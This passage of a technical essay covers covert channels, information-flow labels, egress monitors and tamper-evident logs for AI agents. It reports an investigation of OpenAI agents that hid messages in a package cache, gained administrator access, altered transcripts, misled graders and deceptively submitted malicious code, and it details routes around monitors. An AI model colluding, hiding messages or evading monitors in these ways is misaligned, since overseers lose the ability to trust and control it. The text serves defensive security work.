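| Domain | Data sent directly to an unlisted site | Uploads to a stranger's account on a listed site, and requests that a listed site redirects |
| Exact public address | Private data written into a new address | The agent's choice among public addresses |
| Session token | Uploads to a stranger's account | Anything the user's own account can publish |

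### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data, copies the label to anything made from that data, and checks it before the agent acts. It can therefore be used to treat a payroll file differently from a press release, which is not possible with the controls described above.

Anything a language model reads may affect everything it writes, so after one untrusted page, a cautious system has to treat all the model's later output as untrusted. In 2023, Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern as a way around this. A planning model chooses the actions but never sees untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but cannot use tools.

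Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, combine this pattern with labels. In CaMeL, the planning model writes a program that passes data between tools. According to Kolluri and colleagues, the plan cannot depend on what the tools return, so CaMeL is poorly suited to requests such as "do whatever is on today's to-do list". FIDES, from Microsoft, lets the planner look at hidden data if necessary, but then restricts what the planner may do.

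*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) defines the labels in FIDES. Each label records whether the data is trusted and who may read it. Anything made from two pieces of data is trusted only if both pieces are, and only people who may read both may read the result.

Consider a budget file that only Ann and Bob may read:

1. Ann asks the agent to summarise the budget alongside a supplier's web page and to send the summary to Bob. Her request is trusted, so the planner starts in a trusted state.
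2. The agent reads the budget, which has the label "trusted, readers Ann and Bob". FIDES stores the contents in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
3. The agent reads the supplier's page, which has the label "untrusted, readers everyone". A hidden sentence on it asks for the budget to go to an outsider. FIDES stores the page in a second variable, so the planner does not see that sentence.
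4. The quarantined model writes the summary. The page makes it untrusted, and the budget limits its readers to Ann and Bob.
5. The planner asks to send the summary to Bob. The action and the recipient come from Ann's request, and Bob is a permitted reader, so the message goes out.
6. Suppose the planner had opened the page itself and obeyed the hidden sentence. Its state would now be untrusted, and the outsider is not among the budget's readers. The request to send the file fails both checks, and FIDES blocks it.

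The block works even if nobody recognises the attack, and rewording the budget would not get around it, because the new version keeps the old label. But the labels do not make the summary accurate. Text on the page could still cause the quarantined model to leave something out, and Bob would receive a misleading summary.

FIDES can also relax a label when the quarantined model is restricted to answering yes or no. The answer still comes from untrusted text, but it carries only one bit, which is too little to contain an instruction. A policy might let the planner use such an answer to decide whether to create a calendar event.

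### Security and lost usefulness

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacks set in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. With GPT-4o, attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent. They succeeded 21 times against FIDES with its policy checks switched off, about as often as against the best earlier defence that makes attacks less likely to succeed without ruling them out. With the checks on, no attack succeeded.

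The zero excludes three attacks that AgentDojo's scoring counted as successes. The researchers inspected them and set them aside because the policy allowed the action or the attack changed only some text. They had also marked as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks used. In a real deployment, someone has to decide which files and fields to distrust, and FIDES cannot stop an attack through a field wrongly marked as trusted.

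The checks made the agents much less useful. The table gives the share of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, completion fell from about 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES. Some of this loss is the policy working as intended. Many of the banking tasks, for instance, tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is what an attacker would want. The rest comes from the model's mistakes in handling variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Both models are old by late-2026 standards, so losses from these mistakes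 have probably shrunk.

Kolluri and colleagues object to the comparison because an unprotected agent in real use does not act freely. Products like GitHub Copilot ask a person to approve each important action. They therefore measured the share of tasks an agent could finish without asking anyone. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent that needed approval for every important action finished 24.3%, and FIDES finished 50.1%. Their own version of FIDES, which gives the planner the labels and policies so that it can plan around them, finished 59.1%.

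Their version can also ask a person to vouch for a document once instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email lists ten jobs, the user answers one question instead of ten. That should reduce the fatigue behind the 93% approval rate in Claude Code, but a user who vouches for a malicious email has approved all ten jobs. The study assumed that people would always spot and stop an attack.

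Developers can now use this approach in their own agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026) announced that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents.

### What the labels do not cover

FIDES guarantees only that labelled data does not itself reach the wrong person, who may still be able to infer something about it from the agent's behaviour. For example, if an agent emails a supplier only when the budget has money left, the supplier learns something about the budget by receiving the email, even if it contains no budget data. Costa and colleagues also exclude leaks through timing and the length of network messages from the guarantee.

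They considered requiring noninterference, which would cover such inferences, but judged it too restrictive. Under it, an agent that had read anything confidential could no longer use any tool whose effects an outsider might see. Stricter systems usually leak something too. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that most information-flow mechanisms tolerate at least one leaked bit per run, because whether a program ever finishes can depend on a secret.

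The gap can be large for agents that browse. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measured a hostile website's success at inferring users' private queries on a scale from 0 to 1. Four defences, including FIDES, lowered it by less than 0.03, while fetching a fixed amount of material regardless of the query lowered it from 0.89 to 0.39.

### A monitor for outgoing messages

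An egress monitor inspects what the agent sends. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, describes one designed on the assumption that the agent is already trying to leak data to an approved destination. It looks for known secrets such as passwords, as ordinary filters do, and also for ways a harmless-looking message could carry hidden data.

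Each outgoing text passes through a series of stages. Early stages standardise the characters and the order of data fields, and search for credentials and random-looking blocks of text. Later stages can even out spacing and word choice, and control when messages leave. The monitor also sets a limit on suspicious bits for each destination. It counts the most data a block of text could carry, so 1,000 characters of base64, a standard way to write binary data as text, count as 6,000 bits even if they are an innocent attachment. Once a destination reaches its limit, the monitor can delay or cancel further suspicious messages.

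Metere tested the monitor by running programs that hid random bits in messages and measuring how much a receiver could still recover. By default, the monitor makes only changes that a reader would not notice, and it blocks text it identifies with high confidence as credentials. It records anything else it finds without changing or blocking it.

| Where the bits were hidden | Capacity removed by default | Capacity removed with every stage active |
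|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters, lookalike letters, order of fields | 100% | 100% |
| Spacing, punctuation, synonyms, base64 blocks | 0%, but flagged every time | 100% |
| Time between messages | Not tested | 100% |

On average, the default setting removed 60.2% of the capacity. Running every stage removed all of it in these tests, but that setting rewrites the agent's wording and delays messages so that they leave at a steady pace. Rounding the sending times left about a fifth of the timing channel intact.

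The 100% figures apply only to the methods tested. Metere wrote both the monitor and the programs that tried to get past it, and ran each text test 20 times. The stage that removes synonyms uses fixed rules, so it probably won't catch word choices those rules don't cover. An optional stage has a language model rephrase the whole message, but Metere did not measure its effect. If that model is unavailable, the message goes out unchanged.

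Some outputs bypass the monitor. It receives the text of a message but not interactive elements such as buttons, or the delivery information sent with the text. It can alter images and audio only if the host system adds a second checkpoint for them, and even then an image's overall brightness can carry up to three bits. It does not alter files with a trusted program's signature. Because the checkpoint handles messages, the directory names that OpenAI's agents created in a package cache would have bypassed it unless the host had also sent those requests through it.

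One channel stays open at any setting, because the agent can still choose whether to send a message. If its job is to send a daily report, that choice can carry one bit a day.

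## What logs can and cannot show

A designer who can't remove a channel or narrow it enough can only leave it open and record its use. Gligor calls this deterrence, because users who expect someone to notice are less likely to try. The US criteria weakened the deterrent by requiring that systems be able to audit their storage channels, but not that anyone turn the auditing on. Deterrence may also work less well on agents than on people. OpenAI's agents expected a grader to read their transcripts, and many looked for ways to mislead it. Logs can still provide evidence afterward.

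### What an audit has to establish

An audit trail should let someone establish that a covert channel was used and identify the sender and receiver. Gligor adds that users must not be able to avoid the recording, and that false alarms must be rare enough for an auditor to tell covert use from ordinary work.

The inode table channel is hard to identify from logs. The sender opens a file to take the last free place in the table, and the receiver opens a file to find out whether a place is free. Ordinary programs also open files all the time. When these calls succeed, all three leave the same record of a process opening a file. A failed call is more informative, because the error tells the process something about the system's state. But some errors can occur when any of several tables is full, so even a failure may not identify the channel.

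An auditor who finds a channel in use usually can't read the message, because the sender may have encrypted it. According to Gligor, the auditor can't even tell information from noise in the audit trail, unless it is all 0s or all 1s. The auditor can still estimate how much the sender could have sent. In ten minutes, the inode table channel, at 47.6 bits per second, could carry at most about 28,600 bits, or just under four kilobytes. That is enough for 55 encryption keys of the size in Millen's example.

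Some timing channels leave no usable record. Almost everything a processor does involves the memory bus, so logging a channel that uses the bus would mean logging nearly every instruction. The page cache poses a similar problem for anyone monitoring agents. A log of file access may show that a program read part of a file, but not whether that part was already in memory.

### Recording the shared variable

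In the early 1990s, an audit record typically listed the process, the object it used, their secrecy levels, the type of event and whether it succeeded. Shieh and Gligor (1990), in *Auditing the use of covert storage channels in secure systems*, argued that the auditing required by the US criteria would by itself miss many uses of covert channels. They proposed adding fields for the channel's variable.

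These fields matter most when a call succeeds, because the result alone doesn't show whether the call changed the variable, revealed it or did something unrelated. The fields are not always enough, because several channels can share one call, which lets users disguise a message as noise. The auditor therefore also has to keep information about how the channels interact.

Shieh and Gligor built an audit tool for Secure Xenix that had been in operation since July 1989. In their experiments, it detected all use of storage channels without a false alarm. This is a strong result, but it comes from one system whose designers had already spent years looking for its channels, and this kind of tool cannot record a variable that nobody has identified.

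A log of refused requests would not be enough because, as Shieh and Gligor (1996) point out, this kind of leak need not involve any attempt at unauthorised access. OpenAI's agents, for example, had permission to create the directories that carried their messages.

The table applies these requirements to a package cache like the one at OpenAI.

| What to record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
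| The agent and run behind each request | Who sent or received, which an account name cannot show if agents share the account |
| The operation and its result | Whether the request changed anything |
| The attribute it changed, such as a directory name | What the sender could have put there |
| The names that each listing returned | What the receiver could have seen |

Logging the data in the last row could take a lot of space. One listing of the July board had reached 14 MB by the second day, so a thousand such listings would fill 14 GB. A service could instead record every change to the directory and the time of each listing. An auditor could then work out what the agent saw.

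### Logs as a channel

A log is also a file, and an agent can influence its contents without permission to edit it. The recorder writes down the file names and commands the agent chooses. In Kemmerer's matrix, every logged operation therefore counts as modifying the log, even one that only reads a file, and anyone who can open the log can see the change.

Developers may want agents to read one another's logs, for example to find out why an earlier job failed. But this lets information flow from every recorded agent to every agent that reads the log, and the policy has to specify whether that flow is allowed. If two agents must stay separate, neither should be able to read the other's log. If a log quotes a confidential file, it needs the same secrecy level as the file. A log from an agent that has read untrusted web pages is also untrusted, because it may contain a prompt injection.

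Even a missing entry can carry information. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that posted automatic status updates to the July message board. When the updates stopped, other agents could tell that its container had been reset.

The simplest remedy is to give each agent a separate log that only reviewers can read. Encryption can further limit what the log leaks. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for logging what agents do, encrypts the contents of each entry by default and lets a reviewer see selected entries. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' tool calls from a separate machine, makes old contents unrecoverable after a set period but keeps a record of each decision. Someone who can see the encrypted log may still learn something from the number and timing of entries.

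### Records that the agent cannot alter

A log is weak evidence if the agent it describes can edit it. If the log is kept outside the sandbox, the agent would have to break into another system to edit it. Append-only storage allows new entries but blocks changes to old ones. If someone gets past both barriers, a hash chain can reveal the change.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short value. Changing the text changes the value, and with a good function nobody has a practical way to find a second text that gives the same one. In *aiAuthZ*, the hash of each entry covers its contents, its number and the hash of the entry before it. Writing *H* for the hash function and *h₀* for an agreed starting value, a log with three entries looks like this:

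*h₁ = H(h₀, 1, "read the budget")*

*h₂ = H(h₁, 2, "created a directory")*

*h₃ = H(h₂, 3, "ran the tests")*

If someone changes entry 2 to "listed a directory", a reviewer who recalculates its hash will find that it differs from the stored *h₂*. The forger can replace *h₂*, but then *h₃* no longer matches, because it depends on *h₂*. If the forger also replaces *h₃*, the chain is consistent again, and the reviewer can detect the change only by comparing *h₃* with a copy stored somewhere the forger cannot reach.

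| Change to the log | Does the chain alone reveal it? | Does an outside copy of *h₃* reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Editing entry 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Deleting entry 2 | Yes, the numbers skip from 1 to 3 | Yes |
| Deleting entry 3 | No | Yes |
| Editing entry 2 and recalculating *h₂* and *h₃* | No | Yes |
| Never recording an action | No | No |
| Recording a false entry in the first place | No | No |

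An outside copy of a log protects only the entries recorded before the copy was made. If the operator stores a copy every hour, a forger with full control of the log can still rewrite any entries added since the last copy.

The last two rows of the table show a more basic limit. A hash chain protects whatever the recorder wrote, even if it was false or incomplete. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes completeness from its design goals. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes a test that introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's harness, the software that runs the agent, kept about itself. A hash chain over that log revealed none of them, while a log kept outside the harness revealed all 28.

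The test is small, but the result follows from how the two logs work. An outside log can expose a missing entry because it records the action independently. It can show that an agent did *not* do something only if it covers every route the agent could have used. For example, a package service can log all the requests it receives, but it has no record of files that two agents exchange through a shared disk.

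Who controls the outside log also matters. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log run within the same organisation still requires others to trust that organisation. Such a log may be enough for a company checking its own agents, but an outside investigator may want a copy of the latest hash from someone other than the company.

### The METR investigation as a test

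When Wijk and colleagues investigated OpenAI's July message board, they had a copy of the board and transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. These are much better records than most auditors can expect. By matching the two, they could often identify who wrote a message, who read it and why. Much of this would have been uncertain from the board alone.

The part of the cache that held the board contained about 20 million files and directories, of which only the 1.2 million board entries had the "zz" prefix. The investigators worked with an OpenAI researcher to check the rest and found nothing that looked like deliberate communication. But in a sample of these, over 90% were related to cheating on hacking tasks, and under 5% looked like ordinary use of the cache. Sorting messages from other activity would have been much harder if the agents had not labelled them.

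OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators reported that their data was incomplete, OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts that mentioned the board's location and prefix. An agent that communicated only by another route could have been missing from both sets.

The investigators estimated how much of the board's activity their transcripts covered by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the activity, but the transcripts contained only a little over 90% of it. Container resets had erased some actions, and some transcripts ended early. The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20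 exact times from OpenAI.

The surviving records were not entirely reliable because agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had changed its messages but could not rule it out. If OpenAI had stored a daily hash of the board elsewhere, it could have checked whether a copy saved on a given day was still intact.

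Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. This work used about $400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI provided for free, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could, but they often had to rely on the agents' judgment.

Some of that judgment was poor. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent in the incident had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description, and the agent reviewing its transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive.

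GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation and made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed. They especially worried that reading about collusion might make the model more likely to collude, a risk whenever an agent is given a log to read. They believe that human researchers with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that they could not have done the work in the time available without AI.

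The evidence that the board existed and that the main events happened is strong, because the investigators could compare messages with the actions that produced them. Their findings about motives are less certain. For example, AI agents classified 100 agents' reasons for joining the attack, and the investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

### How much AI investigators find

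*How good are slop-vestigators?* introduces MessageBoardAuditBench, a test of AI investigators based on the wiki case. Each model was given the wiki's logs and had up to two hours, without web search, to explain what happened in a report of 2,500 to 3,000 words. The benchmark's developers took 38 findings from the collusion.wiki report and checked that each could be found in the data.

The developers say that the best models cover up to 51% of the findings. That figure appears to come from Claude Opus 5's average score of 51.5%, which doesn't measure coverage alone. Findings make up 70% of the score, and the other 30% depends on how well the story is told in the report's opening summary. If the grader, another AI model, gives a finding half marks, that finding counts as zero, so the model may have partly covered findings that added nothing to its score.

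More time often helped. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 29% with ten minutes, 38.8% with half an hour and 48.6% with two hours. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, scored only 38.4%, partly because it left out things it had found. When the developers asked it for a longer report, its coverage rose by six percentage points.

Refusals were another obstacle. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every request, and all three two-hour runs with Claude Opus 5 switched to an older model partway through. Wijk and colleagues had a similar problem with GPT-5.6 Sol until OpenAI let them use it without its filters for hacking-related content. An investigator without the developer's help may not have that option.

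OpenAI's models were less likely than others to suggest that the agents on the wiki came from an AI company. To test whether the models were protecting OpenAI, the developers changed the logs so that the agents appeared to come from Anthropic. OpenAI's models still named a company less often than other models did, and the developers found no statistically significant bias towards any company. They put the chance of a deliberate cover-up at about 5%.

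The benchmark gives models a fixed set of logs, so it does not test whether they can recognise that the logs are incomplete and ask for more. Wijk and colleagues had to do this with their first set of logs in the METR investigation, and it proved important. From their experience with coding agents, the benchmark's developers suspect that models are not very good at asking for missing information.

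## Testing the result and deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

Logs can miss the use of a channel, so someone has to decide before a system runs which of its remaining channels to tolerate. In US government practice, the developer analysed and tested the system, and a separate official then declared that it could operate with a given set of safeguards. Gligor calls this step accreditation. A company that deploys agents has to choose someone to make this decision.

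### What a test has to show

A developer can estimate a channel's rate by calculation, but testing always means measuring the system after the remedies are in place. The tester first checks whether a listed channel is real by giving a sending program and a receiving program the same permissions as the agents and seeing whether random bits get across. A second run with the sender idle shows how often ordinary activity looks like a signal.

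The tester measures the channel's rate with and without the remedy, because a faulty test program would record a rate of zero even if the remedy did nothing. A working program may still not use the channel in the fastest way, as with Hu's test of fuzzy time, so a reliable measurement gives only a minimum for the channel's capacity. The calculation should give a maximum, so if the measured rate is higher, the calculation is wrong.

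The test must also cover every attribute of the shared resource. After OpenAI rebuilt its package cache, a test that only tried to upload a file without credentials could have passed even though agents could still leave messages in directory names.

Gligor asks developers to record the speed of the components and the system's starting state and configuration so that other people can repeat the result. The test plan should include the expected and actual outcomes. If administrators can adjust a delay, developers should also record its setting.

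Testing also has to estimate how often an agent will use a channel that exists. Agents' behaviour varies, so this takes many runs. If an agent doesn't use the channel in any of 50 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. A new model or a harder task could also change that rate. A low measured capacity is therefore a better reason to accept a channel than an agent's failure to use it in a test.

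### What the US criteria required, and what NIST asks today

The Orange Book required covert channel analysis only in its three highest classes, B2, B3 and A1. The table compares these classes with SC-31, the corresponding entry in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalogue of security measures from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

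| Standard | Channels to look for | Rate | Testing and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| B2 | Storage | Measure or estimate the maximum for each channel | Test how well the remedies reduce the rate |
| B3 | Storage and timing | Same as B2 | Same as B2 |
| A1 | Storage and timing | Same as B2 | Same as B2, with formal methods in the analysis |
| SC-31 | Storage, timing or both, as the organisation chooses | Estimate the maximum | Optional |

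At class B2 and above, the developer also had to document the trade-offs in restricting channels and the rates of known storage channels the audit could not detect. For B3, Gligor tells developers to identify every component that could give a program an independent source of time. At A1, the developer applied formal methods to a mathematical specification of the system. Gligor recommends checking the source code as well, because a channel may appear only there.

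SC-31's three optional additions are to test some of the channels to see which are exploitable, reduce their maximum rates to values the organisation sets, and measure rates in the system's operating environment. NIST warns that rates measured in a laboratory may differ significantly from rates in operation. It considers covert channel analysis meaningful where information could cross between security domains, as on a system that holds export-controlled data and connects to outside networks. An agent that reads confidential files and browses the web similarly combines access to protected data with a connection to outside networks.

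Few organisations have to do any of this. According to CSF Tools' *SC-31*, a reference page on security standards, the control is not in NIST's low, moderate or high baseline, the sets of measures that NIST suggests as starting points. In its August 2025 update, NIST did not list SC-31 among the changes and left the baselines as they were (NIST, 2025). That month it also proposed versions of its control catalogue adapted to AI, with use cases for single agents and for several agents working together. In early 2026, it was collecting comments on an outline for predictive AI before publishing a first draft. An organisation that deploys agents therefore has to choose SC-31 for itself and set its own limits.

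### Where 0.1 and 1 bit per second came from

The Orange Book's guidance for developers described a channel's bandwidth as "high" if it exceeded 100 bits per second, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It described less than 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings, and recommended that systems be able to audit channels that could exceed 0.1 bits per second.

Gligor admits that the two lower values "are not justified based on any specific policy". They reflect a judgment that closing channels slows a system down and that most users could accept a leak of 1 bit per second. An ordinary set of containers on one drive would fail badly by these standards, since the disk channel that Jiang and Wang measured carries 20,000 bits per second.

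*Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) shows how much lowering a channel's rate can disrupt legitimate use. In its example, a database keeps copies of its less secret records at higher levels. When a low-level user changes a record, every higher-level user must accept the change, and a single refusal cancels it. A high-level program can therefore signal by accepting or refusing. The system can add noise by making users refuse at random, but this also blocks legitimate changes. The table applies the paper's model to 15 users, with capacities calculated from the standard formula for this type of channel.

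| Chance that each user refuses | Capacity per attempt | Average attempts for an honest change |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 1 |
| 10% | 0.15 bits | 4.9 |
| 30% | 0.005 bits | 211 |

At 30%, the channel has lost more than 99% of its capacity, but the database is almost unusable. Applying the same threshold everywhere would force this trade-off on systems whose data needs little protection.

### Two cases with opposite answers

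Gligor argues that limits should depend on the data, and gives two examples. In the first, a system processes up to 10,000 classified satellite images of crops and has a 10,000-bit-per-second channel. Each image has 512 × 512 points of 8 bits, or about 2.1 million bits, so it takes roughly 200 seconds to leak. In an hour the channel could carry about 18 images, less than 0.2% of the collection, and an auditor would probably notice it running for that long. Gligor concludes that the threat is negligible and that the lower limit could be 10,000 bits per second or higher.

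In the second example, programs use 64-bit encryption keys that stay valid for an eight-hour login session. At 0.1 bits per second, a key leaks in less than 11 minutes. An auditor has little time to notice, and the attacker can use the key for the rest of the session. Gligor suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second, at which the key would take almost nine hours to leak.

| What leaks | At 0.1 bits/s | At 1 bit/s | At 10,000 bits/s |
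|---|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no fact | 10 seconds | 1 second | 0.1 milliseconds |
| A 64-bit key | 10 min 40 s | 64 seconds | 6.4 milliseconds |
| One satellite image | 8 months | 24 days | 3.5 minutes |
| All 10,000 images | 6,600 years | 660 years | 24 days |

Even a limit of 0.002 bits per second is too high to protect the key, because an attacker doesn't need all of it. Half the bits would leak in about four and a half hours. The other 32 bits allow about 4.3 billion combinations, which a modern computer can try quickly. A longer key would help, since an attacker could not guess the rest until nearly all of it had leaked.

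A limit this low may also rule out some remedies. A one-second delay on errors cut Gligor's inode table channel to about 4.2 bits per second, enough to leak the key in 15 seconds. By the same calculation, reaching 1 bit per second would take a delay of about 6.3 seconds. Reaching 0.002 bits per second would take a delay of more than two hours, because the sender can signal through the timing of rare errors. Such a long delay would be impractical, so a system with such keys would need to remove the channel or keep the keys away from it.

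The acceptable rate also depends on who could receive the data. Gligor accepts 1,000 to 10,000 bits per second on a system that holds only Secret and Top Secret data and cannot leak anything below Secret. The same rate may be unacceptable where less trusted users share the machine. For agents, a fast channel could be tolerable between two jobs for one client but not between competing clients.

Channels with similar rates can also differ in how likely anyone is to use them. A processor-scheduling channel might carry 5 to 300 bits per second, but the sender has little control over the schedule. The noiseless directory channel is slower but easier to use. It is also easier to audit correctly, so Gligor thinks a sender may prefer a noisier channel that leaves less certain evidence.

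### Short messages and zero capacity

Capacity describes the rate for very long messages, so a channel can have a capacity of zero and still leak something. Moskowitz and Kang describe a noiseless channel on which the first bit takes one tick of the clock, the second takes two, the third four, and so on. Sending *n* bits takes 2^*n* − 1 ticks, which gives a capacity of

*C = lim n / (2^n − 1) = 0, as n → ∞*

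The channel delivers a four-bit message without error in 15 ticks. If a tick is one second, a 16-bit message takes about 18 hours and a 64-bit key would take over 500 billion years. The channel is too slow to leak the key, but in 15 seconds it can reveal which of 16 categories a patient's illness belongs to.

Moskowitz and Kang therefore propose a "small message criterion" in addition to the limit on capacity. It specifies the length of message that the system may leak, how quickly, and how accurately. They let the people responsible for the system choose these values, which can be stricter for more sensitive data.

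The database shows why a limit on capacity is not enough. In the noisiest setting, each user refuses 30% of the time. The high-level program can send one signal by refusing every time, so that no change succeeds, and the other by agreeing every time. The low-level program needs to see only one success to recognize the second signal, and it has a 95% chance of seeing one within about 310 attempts. An ordinary change takes 211 attempts on average, so the noise slows the database's ordinary work about as much as it slows the leak of one fact.

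### When one bit can do the damage

In June 2026, Schroeder de Witt turned the problem of short messages into a broader argument, starting from Lampson's example of a bill. The customer cannot inspect the program that writes the bill and can check only that the amount looks plausible. They can limit how many bits the bill carries, but they cannot control what those bits are about.

Schroeder de Witt argues that people who rely on such a limit implicitly assume that the program won't use the few bits it can leak on the most damaging fact it can access. An ordinary program has no reason to choose a customer's credit score over any other part of the record, but a "strategic" sender, one that reasons about the effects of what it sends, can single it out.

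The receiver also has to know what the bit refers to. Two agents with similar training may both recognise that the important question about a borrower is whether the person will default. Game theorists call an obvious choice that people can reach without discussion a Schelling point. If both agents settle on the same question, the channel has to carry only the answer. Limiting how much information leaks then does not usefully limit the harm, which is the core of the strategic confinement problem.

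Capacity already allows for any code the parties might use, so one could object that this is just compression. Schroeder de Witt agrees that the limit on information still holds, but says the danger lies in the choice of what to send. Researchers in quantitative information flow, which measures leaks by their value to an attacker, have studied a similar gap between how much leaks and how much harm it does. In their models, the analyst usually specifies what the attacker values, but agents might work that out themselves.

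The argument has precedents. A person who wrote a Trojan horse in the 1980s could also tell it which fact to send, and Gligor's key example already assumes a sender who targets the most valuable data. Agents might add the ability to do this without a prior arrangement. The paper reports no experiment, but it cites studies in which language models settled on the same choices in coordination games. It also cites preliminary work suggesting that independent agents' success depends on shared material and repeated interaction. This work gives the idea some support, but choosing the same word in a game is easier than choosing the same secret question and the same signal for "yes".

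According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on leakage still supports a conclusion about harm if at least one of three conditions holds:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge to settle on the same harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact, meaning the average number of bits needed to convey it.

A simple program that anyone can inspect may meet the first condition, but a capable agent is unlikely to. Two copies of one model probably fail the second, and any model fails it if an outsider has used a prompt injection to tell the agent what to look for.

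The third condition can be very demanding. A yes-or-no fact has an entropy of one bit if both answers are equally likely. If only 1% of patients have a certain diagnosis, the entropy of whether a given patient has it is

*−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.08 bits*

Keeping the leak just below the entropy isn't enough either. If a fact is equally likely to be true or false, a channel that delivers half a bit can still give the receiver the right answer 89% of the time. Elsewhere in the paper, Schroeder de Witt uses a stricter standard, under which the channel must carry almost no information about the fact. That standard is safer, and meeting it usually means removing the channel or never giving the agent the fact.

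### When the harm needs bulk data

The argument is much weaker when a leak does harm only if a large amount of data gets out. Suppose a company is protecting a terabyte of data that can't be compressed further, and a thief needs nearly all of it. Copying it would take about ten months even at 300,000 bits per second, the fastest average rate that Neela and colleagues measured on their main test machine. Choosing cleverly what to send first would not help the thief much. Schroeder de Witt accepts that the older reasoning usually still holds in such cases.

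It can be hard to tell whether a case belongs in this group. Gligor measured the satellite leak by the share of images lost, which makes sense if their value lies in the whole collection. But one image may matter far more than the rest, and the channel can leak a single image in less than four minutes. An agent that can interpret the images could also leak only a conclusion, such as whether a country's harvest has failed, which takes one bit. Gligor noted that information about the source of the images might need a higher classification and separate handling. Conclusions that agents draw from the images may need the same treatment.

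If an outsider already holds an encrypted copy of the terabyte, leaking its 256-bit key is as bad as leaking all the data. When judging how much harm a small leak could do, an analyst should therefore consider what the receiver already has or could get by another route.

### What to write in an acceptance decision

The written decision should let someone who was not involved see which risks the organisation accepted and why. The table gives an example for an invented company that runs agents for two competing clients in separate containers on one drive. It uses Jiang and Wang's rates and their channel, which relies on the time taken to store a file. A real decision would use the company's own measurements.

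| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| The policy | Neither client's agents may inform the other's |
| The system tested | Versions of the model, sandbox and operating system, with the drive and its settings |
| The channel and the test | Random bits passed between two containers through storage delays |
| Rates before and after the remedy | 20,000 bits/s in containers, about 1,200 in virtual machines |
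| The most damaging short message | Whether one client will bid for a contract: one bit, secret for a month |
| The most damaging bulk leak | A one-gigabyte archive, which would take 77 days at the lower rate |
| What the logs can show | Only ordinary requests to store files |
| The cost of removal | A second machine |
| The decision | Reject the remedy and use separate machines |

If the company had considered only how long it would take to copy the whole archive, it might have accepted the virtual machines, since nobody could do that within a month. But the bid could leak in less than a thousandth of a second. If both sets of agents worked for one client whose policy allowed them to communicate, the company could leave the channel open and save the cost of the second machine.

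The decision should also list what the analysts did not examine, such as an outside service whose code they could not see, and any channels that might work together. It should name a person with the authority to accept the loss, preferably someone outside the team that built the system. It should also give an expiry date and list the changes that require a new test before then, including a new model, tool or shared service, and any newly published technique that makes a known channel faster.
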